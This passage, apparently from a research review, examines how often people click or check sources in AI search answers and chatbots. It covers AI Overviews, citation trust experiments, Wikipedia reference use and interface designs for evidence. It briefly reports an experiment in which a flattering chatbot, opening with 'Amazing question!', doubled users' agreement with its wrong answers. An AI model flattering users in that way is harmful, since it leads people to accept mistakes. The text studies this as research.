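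The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the highest-ranked results. Moving an Overview down the page might not restore those clicks, because Google may put Overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. Searches with Overviews lower down had a higher click rate, 0.68 compared with 0.32, which suggests that they were different kinds of search.

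Agarwal and Sen counted all clicks on the results page except those on advertisements and Google's own features, so their figure of 0.38 includes clicks on sources cited in the Overview. People did not open enough citations to make up for the ordinary results they skipped. But the paper, a preliminary draft, doesn't report citation clicks separately, so Pew's 1 per cent is still the better guide to how often people open citations.

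In the experiment, 28 per cent of searches with an Overview led to at least one outside click, compared with 9 per cent in Pew's data. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly instead of inferring them, and they studied active desktop users. Either difference could explain part of the gap. But clicks fell by a similar proportion in both studies, which makes it more plausible that Overviews caused most of the drop Pew observed.

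The results for AI Mode are less certain because many people avoided it, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing a different one that forced Google back to plain links. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 with ordinary Google and 0.64 with Overviews hidden, averaged over all searches. About 70 per cent of their searches led to no outside click, compared with 60 per cent with ordinary Google and 50 per cent with Overviews hidden. People who dislike getting answers from AI probably left first, which would make the click rate among those who remained too low. But Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which would make the rate too high.

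People who lost their Overviews rated the quality of Google's information, and how easy it was to find, as highly as people who kept them. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. That may be right, but the ratings don't measure which group's beliefs were more accurate.

### When the reader is already at a newspaper

A second large experiment, run on The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024, had a rather different result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. The newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers, when they first used the site's search box, to see either ordinary results or the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles.

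With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points. The share followed by a click on a cited article rose by 14 points, which offset two thirds of that loss. Follow-up searches without a click rose by 11 points. Readers opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more, so they opened about 6 per cent more articles in all.

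The 14-point rise contrasts sharply with Pew's 1 per cent. People who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read articles, whereas many Google users want a fact. The Post's readers had also already chosen the publisher, and every link led to another page on the same site. The trial shows that putting an answer above the links doesn't always lead to low click rates, but it didn't measure how people treat citations on the open web.

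It also shows that clicks per search can fall while reading goes up. Clicks per search can also rise while reading goes down, if people stop using search engines. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht on people who had started using chatbots every week. They searched as much as before for about five months, but then their use of ordinary search engines fell to 21.7 per cent below its earlier average. Google's click rate doesn't include questions that people ask a chatbot instead of Google.

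### Chatbots against search engines

In an experiment reported in *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) assigned about 1,500 Americans to use either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks by criteria set in advance. Participants could also go to other websites, and their browser recorded which sites they visited.

In the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' study *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, 12 per cent of the ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73 per cent of the Google users. The ChatGPT users were faster, and they chose correctly more often despite opening far fewer sources, at least when ChatGPT was good at the task. In the theme park task, where the information was harder to find, 59 per cent of them picked the correct park, compared with 39 per cent of the Google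 users.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the AI tool is wrong. The experiments, run in 2023, used models that are now very old. In each of five rounds, ninety people had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned ordinary links. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources. The last round included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model tended to mix up the car's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down.

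| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct choices in the first four rounds | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices in the 4Runner round | 47% | 93% |

The difference in the first four rounds could easily be due to chance. In the 4Runner round, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice. None of them asked again about a particular car or measurement. The tool gave the other 24 the right figures, often after they had put the question in their own words or broken it into parts, so they chose correctly without having to catch a mistake. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

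Taken at face value, these percentages imply that the AI tool would lead to more correct choices overall only if fewer than about 6 per cent of questions were like the one about the 4Runner. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on a three-point difference that may not exist. But the calculation shows why Kaiser and colleagues could find an advantage for AI where Spatharioti and colleagues found a large disadvantage. A tool that is nearly always right can help people who never check it, even though they do badly on the questions it gets wrong.

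In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. They gave 120 people an AI tool based on the older GPT-3, because its token probabilities were available. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 per cent or less. A third also saw the more probable measurements in green. In the final round, where the tool's first answer was likely to contain a mistake, 26 per cent of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of the group shown only red and 58 per cent of the group shown both colours.

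The colours worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. In the first group, 19 people asked the tool outright to compare the two cars in both of the last two rounds, and only two asked a useful follow-up question. In the groups with colours, 5 of the 24 people who asked for such a comparison followed up in the round where the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did in the round where it was likely to be wrong.

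The experiment made a second query unusually likely to correct a mistake, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the final round. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake when asked again. The experiment also provided no sources to open, so it measured whether people doubted an answer, not whether they traced it. People who saw the colours were more likely to complain about the missing sources.

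### Why a missing click isn't a missing check

The 12 and 73 per cent don't show that people who use generative AI trust its recommendations without checking them further. *Generative KI auf dem Weg zum Shopping-Gatekeeper* (2025), a German press release from the institute behind the theme-park study, the Nürnberg Institut für Marktentscheidungen, concludes that they apparently tend to, and this may be true. But a ChatGPT user has an answer before clicking anything, while a Google user who opens no pages has only titles and short extracts, which probably aren't enough to tell her which theme park is best, so she has to click to get an answer. A fair comparison would require knowing how many Google users found an answer on one site and then went to another to check it. The institute says that clicking through several sources was key to Google users' success, so some probably did compare sites,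 but it doesn't say how many.

The same problem affects the experiment with hidden Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found 61 clicks per 100 searches without an Overview and 38 with one. Suppose that, without an Overview, 57 clicks were to find the answer and 4 were to check it against another page. If, with an Overview, 30 clicks were to find out more and 8 were to check the Overview, then checks doubled while clicks fell by more than a third. If 37 were to find out more and 1 was to check, then checks fell by three quarters. Agarwal and Sen's results are compatible with either.

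People did not check much before AI answers arrived, either. In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), an early randomised comparison, participants using either tool tended to accept what they read and showed little inclination to question the sources, according to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*. *ChatGPT vs. Google* reports that the chatbot did better on straightforward questions but worse on fact-checking, where it often failed to correct a mistake in the user's own question. Google users had to open more pages, but reading a page to find an answer does not show that they doubted it.

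Lee and colleagues make a similar point about their newspaper readers. After seeing an answer, a reader may click for detail, to verify something, or to fill a gap, and one who doesn't click may be satisfied or have lost interest.

Fewer clicks also matter because someone who reads only an AI summary of the Deseret News report has one more link between her and the testimony than someone who opens the report, even if neither would ever have checked the newspaper. She may also miss Gallup's doubts. The experiment gives good evidence that Overviews put more people in this position, but the effect shouldn't be exaggerated, since more than half of the searches with Overviews hidden also ended without anyone opening an outside page.

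### How often Wikipedia readers open a reference

An AI answer with links is more like a Wikipedia article than a page of search results. Like the article, it gives the information first and the sources second, so readers don't have to open a source to get the answer.

*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used references during four weeks in 2018 and four in 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29 per cent of page views. The rate was 0.56 per cent on desktop and 0.13 per cent on phones. Over a month, 93 per cent of the cited web addresses got no clicks.

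People clicked a source in Google's AI summaries on 1 per cent of visits, about three times the rate for Wikipedia references. This doesn't show that people check AI summaries more often. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long with at least three links, whereas a Wikipedia article may have its references several screens down. Someone using Google is also already looking for a page to read, and may open a cited source for that reason. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that people regularly opened citations before AI and then stopped.

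Piccardi and colleagues also found evidence about why people click. Readers opened references on 0.68 per cent of views of short articles and 0.27 per cent of views of long ones. They clicked more on low-quality articles than on good ones of similar length. When an article grew substantially between the two periods, its click rate tended to fall. The researchers infer that readers turn to the references mostly when the article doesn't contain what they want. If so, people often click citations to find more information, and counting every click as a check would overstate how often they check claims.

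Click counts can also miss readers who check a source without opening it. On a computer, holding the cursor over a footnote number shows the source's title, author and publisher. Desktop readers did this for at least a second on 1.4 per cent of page views, about two and a half times as often as they clicked a reference. It may be enough to show them that the source is a medical journal and not a blog, but it doesn't show whether the source supports the sentence.

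A low rate of opening sources does less harm on Wikipedia than it would in a chatbot. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million reference clicks in one month of 2019. At the average rate, an article with 30,000 views a month would get a reference click on about 87 of them. If one of those readers finds that the source doesn't support the article, she can correct it for everybody who reads it later. If 30,000 people each got their own answer from a chatbot and 1 per cent opened a source, 300 people would check. But anyone who found a mistake could normally correct only her own belief, which wouldn't help the 29,700 who didn't check. So AI answers may need more checking per reader than Wikipedia does to give the same protection.

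### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would start counting once a person has an answer. For a chatbot user, that is when the sentence appears on the screen; for a search user, it is usually when she reads the claim on a page she has opened or in the extract below a link. The researcher would then count clicks, source checks and attempts to corroborate the answer separately. If a search user learned about the dolphins from a newspaper site, following the newspaper's reference to the journal article would be equivalent to opening a chatbot's citation.

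The researcher would also have to assign people to the tools at random and keep the questions, the underlying pages and the number of visible links the same. Some claims should be false and cite a page that gives the correct fact, so that a careful reader can find the error. The results should include checks per person as well as per answer, because the Post's readers searched more when they had AI answers.

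Several studies cover parts of this comparison. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) showed 4,927 Americans identical information either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results, so content didn't differ, but it studied how much people trusted the information. The Washington Post's trial kept the archive the same and recorded which articles people opened, but not why. Agarwal and Sen plan to add measures of how long people stay on the pages they open and how quickly they come back, which would help distinguish reading from glancing.

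Yazan and colleagues came closest to observing people decide whether to check a particular claim. Their participants could use web search alongside a chatbot's answer and its links. In a pilot, people abandoned the simple search engine provided and went to Google, so the researchers switched to a Google page without AI summaries to keep people from reading a second AI answer instead of a source. But every participant started from a chatbot's answer. A comparison with web search would also need a group that started from the same claims on ordinary web pages with equally good links, and none of these studies had one. We therefore don't yet know whether people check AI answers less often than what they find through web search, though we know fairly well that Google's AI summaries make them open fewer pages.

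## What decides whether a person checks, and what checking achieves

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people already had a chatbot's answer when they decided whether to look elsewhere, so they were probably trying to check that answer with most of what they opened.

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, including the one about mirror tests. For each question, a chatbot on the page showed an answer with links. Three of its answers, selected at random, were wrong. Participants couldn't move on for the first ten seconds and later had to say which option the chatbot had given, so few can have missed its answer. They could message the chatbot, press a "Web Search" button that opened Google's results for the question, or go to any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

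### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues separated AI pages, such as other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, from ordinary pages. They found that 82 people used ordinary pages to check every question, 63 used them for none, and only 54 used them for some. These counts probably treat Google's list of results as an ordinary page, so someone who read only the list would count as having checked. Some of the 63 turned to AI instead. Only 13 per cent of participants never opened a page or sent the chatbot a message.

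Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened an ordinary page. Opening one depended mostly on the person. In the regression predicting these visits, differences between people account for about 90 per cent of the variation that the measured factors don't explain, and differences between questions account for none.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether a person checked. If a person's trust was one standard deviation higher (a little over one point on a seven-point scale), the odds that she would open an ordinary page were about 93 per cent lower. The researchers treat this as trust that people brought with them, but they asked about it after the six questions. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found three mistakes would probably report less trust, so checking may also have lowered trust.

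When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, and many relied on a feeling that an answer sounded wrong. That feeling was not a good guide, because people did not check wrong answers more often than right ones.

Participants also rarely followed the chatbot's links, which accounted for about 1 per cent of the ordinary pages they visited, or roughly 20 visits out of 2,000. They mostly corroborated the answer through a search instead of tracing it to the chatbot's sources, and their most common reason for settling on an answer was that several sources agreed. The search button made corroboration about as easy as following a link, so the links' share might be higher in a chatbot without one. However, people also rarely open cited sources in ordinary use.

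### What the extra pages achieved

This checking gave people limited protection. For a typical question, the regression implies that they chose correctly roughly 70 per cent of the time when the chatbot was right and about a quarter of the time when it was wrong, which is about what they would get by guessing among the four options.

People who visited more AI pages were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary pages were not. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that verifying an answer with other AI tools can be an alternative strategy. But the finding is a correlation, because participants chose whether to consult a second AI system. Those who did may have been more careful or better at judging answers in ways the survey didn't measure.

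The researchers' breakdown gives some support to that explanation. Participants who used more AI pages got more questions right, but they did no better on questions where they used more of them than usual. The link between AI pages and accuracy appeared only when the chatbot's original answer was correct. A second AI system may have reassured people who would otherwise have rejected a right answer, but there is no clear sign that it helped them catch a wrong one.

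For similar reasons, the result for ordinary pages doesn't show that reading them is useless. People may open the most pages when they are most confused. The researchers also chose questions on which web sources conflict. For example, they asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page on the subject also ranked higher. They also asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key gives 2009, for France, but a reader who found both dates could still choose 2000, when Estonia gave access a legal basis without framing it as a human right.

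Participants who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found, which is a different skill from opening a page. This result is also a correlation.

### Links that nobody opens

A link can affect readers who never follow it. Few people look up the footnotes in a journal article, but an author who cites a paper that doesn't support the claim risks embarrassment if a colleague checks. The presence of a footnote therefore gives readers a reason to trust the claim, whatever the footnote contains. A chatbot with search can attach links to both right and wrong answers, and it has no reputation among colleagues to lose. Its links are a much weaker reason for trust, but readers may still respond to them as they would to an author's footnotes.

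*Human Trust in AI Search*, by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, tested whether links make people trust AI answers more. In March and April 2024, participants read nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They rated each on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. One group of 814 people saw only the text, and another 785 saw the same text with links. The links raised average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are small, with the effect on trust less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but they are probably not due to chance. When Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random 500 times, only 3 per cent of the shuffles produced an effect on trust as large as the real one.

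For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also tested a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers only 0.02 points less than the ones with good links, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers could discover the bad link only by opening it, and the other links still worked. People with links made about one extra click for every three answers, so most of the bad links probably went unopened. This suggests that trust barely fell because people didn't check the bad links, rather than because they saw the problem and trusted the answers anyway.

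Google had supplied bad references of its own for the other two answers. One, about government policy to fight inflation, included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article on that subject. Li and Aral left both answers out of the comparison because neither had a valid version.

Another 817 people saw the answers without links but with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral report that trust fell both with orange alone and with the two colours together, but it was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If each version appeared about half the time, the orange-only answers accounted for almost all of the average fall.

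People who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. They trusted the answers less but didn't examine them for longer, perhaps because they had no links to open. But in the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people could ask the tool follow-up questions, and coloured figures led them to ask more.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, a reply had no citations, one or five. Once ChatGPT had answered, the software searched Google for pages that matched the answer and cited those. Some participants instead saw citations from other people's questions, which had nothing to do with the answer they were given.

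Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation seems to have raised trust about as much as five. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence is weak. In their regression, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations, and the ratings vary so much that this difference could be due to chance.

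They also found that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which is puzzling because both kinds appeared as plain numbers until the reader held the cursor over one and saw its web address. People did this for only about 10 per cent of the answers that had citations. If the other 90 per cent of ratings were unaffected, trust in the answers people checked would have had to fall by nearly three points to produce the overall difference. But when people had checked random citations, they rated their trust at 7.55 on average, only about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the 0.27-point difference may reflect which people happened to be in each group.

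The rating of 7.55 is about the same as for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the citation's effect, or the people who looked may have been doubtful to begin with. Ding and colleagues favour the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, which fits their finding that people who checked reported less trust. But people gave their ratings after checking, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the checking or the lower trust came first. A "check" here also meant only seeing an address, which didn't require a click.

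CJR describes research at Northwestern University that interviewed twenty people who use AI for news about how they judge its answers. They reported scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without opening them. One called trust "a transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. That inference works only if CNN reported what the answer says, which the reader can't learn from the name. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning is, but it would explain why a link raises trust even when readers don't open it.

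Tone may work in a similar way. Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a chatbot that opened its answers with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When its answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants who used a neutral chatbot. They were no less likely to check than the neutral group, and only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions.

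### Meaning to check

People sometimes doubt an answer and still don't check it. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, then write a diary entry about how they had done it. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with its AI summaries turned off. Each group started with 40 people, and 14 of the ChatGPT users and 21 of the Google users finished.

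| What the diary entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging information by the credibility of its source | 0 | 43 |
| Checking it against another source | 3 | 27 |
| Checking it against what the writer already knew | 4 | 4 |
| Intending to check it, with no sign of having done so | 3 | 0 |

Among the ChatGPT users, equal numbers of entries described checking against another source and intending to check but not doing so. One of the doubters suspected that the chatbot's data was out of date, and another did not yet trust a chatbot with health questions, but neither seems to have checked as a result.

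Mittal and colleagues warn against treating these counts as measurements. Two of the three outside checks came from the same person, and people may check things without writing it down. The tools themselves also explain part of the difference between the groups, since Google users had to choose among sites to get any answer. The Google group scored somewhat higher on a test at the end, 12.9 compared with 11.6, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

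People's accounts can also understate what they do. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 33 participants wrote that they always checked, but 82 opened an ordinary page for every question, according to the logs. The survey question was about how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, not how often they checked, so many may not have thought to mention checking.

### When searching strengthens a false belief

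Checking can also leave people more confident in something false. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. The researchers scored these judgments against professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles. In two experiments, they told only one of two groups to search online. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching.

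| Study | Articles | Comparison | Change in false articles rated true, percentage points | Change in true articles rated true, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1, could be chance |
| 3 | Three to six months old | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0, could be chance |
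| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every study, even when people searched months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond. The before-and-after studies are weaker evidence, since people might change some ratings just from being asked again. But the two experiments that compared separate groups also found an increase.

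In the fifth study, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. Searching was linked to more belief in false articles among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison doesn't prove that the unreliable sites caused the change, because people's results depended partly on what they typed.

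When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to sites that told the same story.

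The same thing could happen to someone checking a chatbot. If she types "Asian elephants first to recognise themselves in mirror" into Google, she is using the same words as the pages that contain the mistake. She would probably do better to search for the original question, as the button in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, clearly so in three of the five studies, and most of the news people read is true, so these results don't mean that people should stop searching. If 90 of every 100 articles were true, then with the effects from the first study, searching would lead people to accept six or seven more of the true ones and less than one more of the false ones. They would make fewer mistakes overall. A person who searches only when she is already suspicious would benefit less, because a larger share of the articles she checks would be false.

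Other evidence suggests that searching helps. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, with their average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They hadn't found the videos very credible to begin with, and some might have lowered their ratings on reflection even if they hadn't searched. Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, in which people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. Those who searched the web agreed with it less blindly and answered more accurately, although people with the AI system still did worse overall than people without it.

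Aslett and colleagues found the opposite of the YouTube study even for articles about COVID-19, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. The result may depend on whether there are good pages on the particular claim and whether people's search terms lead to them.

### Effort, stakes and doubt

A simple way to model the decision is to compare what a check might save with what it costs. Let p be the chance, as the reader sees it, that the answer is wrong, C the cost to her of accepting a wrong answer, and e the effort of checking, measured in the same units as C. She checks if

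p × C > e

Suppose she thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in twenty and that checking takes a minute. If a mistake about dolphins would annoy her for five minutes, a check saves her 15 seconds of annoyance on average, so she doesn't bother. If a wrong drug dose could put her in hospital for a week, she could justify spending more than eight hours checking at the same error rate.

Several findings fit this. People who trusted chatbots more, and so presumably expected fewer mistakes, opened fewer ordinary pages. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot opened more, though they gave that rating only after answering. The Northwestern interviewees said they went to authoritative outlets when a news story was important to them, as one would expect when C is large.

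The model can also explain why adding links might not lead to more checking. A link reduces the effort, but if its mere presence makes the answer look more reliable, it also reduces p. Suppose a mistake would waste five minutes of the reader's time, she thinks the chance of a mistake is one in ten, and checking takes a minute. The expected saving is 30 seconds, so she doesn't check. Adding a link cuts the checking time to 15 seconds but also makes her think the chance of a mistake is only one in thirty. The expected saving drops to 10 seconds, so she still doesn't check.

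The model fits less well with people who always or never check. In Yazan and colleagues' study, 145 of the 199 people checked either all six questions or none. The questions differed in difficulty, and the same person was surer of some answers than others, so the model would lead one to expect most people to check some and skip the rest. Their doubts may have been so strong or so weak that the differences between questions didn't matter. It seems at least as likely that they had a general habit of checking chatbots or not, rather than deciding case by case. Such a habit could still be reasonable, since working out p and C for every answer also takes effort.

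Money doesn't explain the habitual checkers either. The experiment paid £12.50 an hour plus, according to one of the paper's two descriptions, ten pence for each correct answer. Someone who thought the chatbot was wrong half the time could expect to gain at most five pence by checking an answer, equal to about 14 seconds of the hourly pay. The 82 people who checked every question must have cared about something else, such as getting the answers right or doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

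People may check as often as the model predicts and still miss the answers that need checking, because the model uses the reader's own estimate of the chance of error, which can be inaccurate. In this experiment, people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Someone who checks a third of her answers without knowing which are doubtful will check only about a third of the wrong ones.

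The formula also assumes that a check always finds a mistake and never creates one. To drop that assumption, let p be the chance that the reader's current belief is wrong, d the chance that checking corrects a wrong belief, and f the chance that it talks her out of a right one. Checking is then worthwhile if

p × d × C > (1 − p) × f × C + e

The second study by Aslett and colleagues gives figures for d and f when an article is false. After searching, 5.8 per cent of the people who had first believed the article changed their rating to false, and 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly rated it false changed their rating to true. Even if searching took no effort, at those rates it would do more good than harm only if over 75 per cent of first judgements were wrong.

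These figures are for false news articles and whatever people happened to find. Someone who doubts "Asian elephants" and opens the 2001 dolphin paper has a much better chance of correcting the mistake, and reading the paper is unlikely to make her abandon a right answer. So the value of a check depends a good deal on which page she reaches, and she is more likely to reach that paper if the chatbot links to it.

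## Designs that shorten the path from a claim to its evidence

To check a chatbot's answer, a reader usually has to open a page, find the passage that bears on the claim and compare the two. Designers have tried to reduce this work, for instance by putting the passage beside the claim. If people don't check because it takes too much effort, this should help. But the choice of passage also determines what the reader doesn't see, and in most of these designs a language model makes that choice.

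### What nine chatbots showed in 2025

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, compared how nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek, presented their references in the first week of July 2025. They asked each chatbot 30 questions and collected 1,517 references in total. Newer versions have since replaced all the ones they tested.

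All nine chatbots placed references inside the text of the answer. Six also used a sidebar, five put references at the foot of the answer, and two put them at the top. References included a web link in eight chatbots, an icon in seven, some text in seven and a number in five. Users could click references in all nine, hover over them for a preview in seven, and highlight text in three, for example to quote it.

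Ouyang and Narechania then asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. They did not mention the references to the students. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22 per cent and 12 per cent. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. The chatbots also gave them different numbers of references to click on, averaging 9.5 per answer for ChatGPT and 2.1 for DeepSeek. Cursor movements are a rough guide to what people read, and the products have changed since. Still, the students seldom opened a source even though they had been told to judge accuracy, which fits the larger studies of ordinary browsing.

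### Where the sources sit on the screen

A fair test of layouts has to use the same chatbot for each one. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 Americans question a chatbot built on Perplexity's search model and write a short essay on a disputed policy, such as universal health care. One group saw no sources. The others saw each source's title, website and a short extract, in one of four layouts. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) tested the same four layouts on 372 people, who first watched a video about using the sources and had to cite at least four of them.

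| Layout | Hovers over source details per person, 2025 | Times a person opened a source, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Card that appears when the cursor is on the citation | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below the answer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar, level with the citations | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 |

People hovered over sources most with the visible lists and opened sources most with the hidden list, but neither count is a good measure of checking. A cursor can cross a large card on its way to something else. People with the hidden list had to click to learn a source's title, so some of their extra visits may have replaced a glance at a preview. The 2025 experiment had the same pattern, with 0.85 clicks per person for the hidden list and 0.32 for the pop-up card. Most people in that experiment opened nothing. Clicks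 were more common in 2026, probably because participants needed sources to cite.

In the 2026 experiment, the layouts made no detectable difference to trust, but sidebar users' essays scored higher for critical thinking than those of people with the hidden list when the chatbot had cited many sources, and lower when it had cited few. Based on the published coefficients, the two groups would score equally at about 18 citations per conversation, though rounding means the figure could be anywhere from 14 to 24. The average conversation had about 26. A language model graded the essays, so this result needs repeating with human graders.

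The sidebar may also persuade people. In the 2025 experiment, people who had the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the policy than people who saw no sources. Few people with the sidebar opened a source, so most of that shift can't have come from reading the sources.

People look at far more evidence when their task is to judge a claim and they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants could open the documents on the same screen as the claim. About two thirds opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. The paper attributes this partly to the lower effort, which is plausible, but fact-checkers also have more reason to look than someone asking a chatbot a casual question.

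### Quoted passages

An answer can also be made largely of quotations. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, built such a system:

1. Software takes the text of the top 50 Google results for a question and cuts it into pieces of about 1,000 characters.
2. A retrieval program picks the ten most relevant pieces. (For two of the four sets of questions, the researchers supplied the sources instead.)
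3. GPT-4 answers in word-for-word quotations from the pieces, with as few words of its own as possible.
4. Software searches the pieces for each quotation and attaches the source where it finds an exact match.
5. The system does this ten times and keeps the answer with the fewest unquoted words.

The fourth step guards against a model changing a word when it quotes. An exact match shows that the words are in the source, so the reader only has to check that they aren't out of context. With a paraphrase, she also has to decide whether it means the same as the original.

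To measure the difference, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the quoted answers more and more freely. They also tested Google's Gemini and a system that wrote an answer first and looked for citations afterwards. Thirty-one paid annotators judged whether the citations supported each sentence in answers to 480 questions, in effect timing themselves as they worked. Quoted answers were the fastest to check. Paraphrasing them added more than 40 per cent to the time, and the answers with citations added afterwards took up to three times as long. Those answers also had more citations per sentence, 3.1 compared with 1.2, which explains some of the delay. The experiment didn't plant errors to test whether the annotators caught them.

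The quoted answers are faster to check but less useful. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system joined four sentences about the films and the directors, and the reader had to work out the answer. A freer version began with "No" and named an Argentine and a British director. Annotators rated the freer answers as more useful, which helps explain why products write that way.

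A compromise is to let the model write freely and show supporting sentences next to the answer, but the number of sentences shown matters. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a fixed selection of evidence with a ranked list that people read one sentence at a time, stopping when they could decide. With the ranked list, people reached the right verdict 94 per cent of the time and read more than they needed in 10 per cent of cases. With the fixed selection, the figures were 74 per cent and 35 per cent.

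### Numbers tied to a table

When an answer draws on structured data, such as a table of match statistics, software can connect each figure to the cell it came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call this symbolically grounded generation. The model writes a placeholder that names a field, such as a certain player's points, and a separate program replaces the placeholder with the value in that field, such as 30. A reader who holds the cursor over the 30 sees which field it came from.

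The model can still name the wrong field, but in 20 basketball summaries, over 99 per cent of the placeholders referred to the right one. A simpler program that searched the table for any matching number was right less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several cells.

To test readers, the researchers took five correct summaries and made false versions by replacing one placeholder with another whose value was within two of the original. Sixty people each judged four summaries, two with the links and two without. With the links, they took 20 per cent less time, found the task 14 per cent easier and felt 5 per cent more confident, but they caught errors no more often.

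The method also protects only the values. A sentence can contain "30" from the right cell and also the claim that it was the player's best game of the season, which may be false. A reader who finds the number correct could easily accept the rest.

### Links from phrase to phrase

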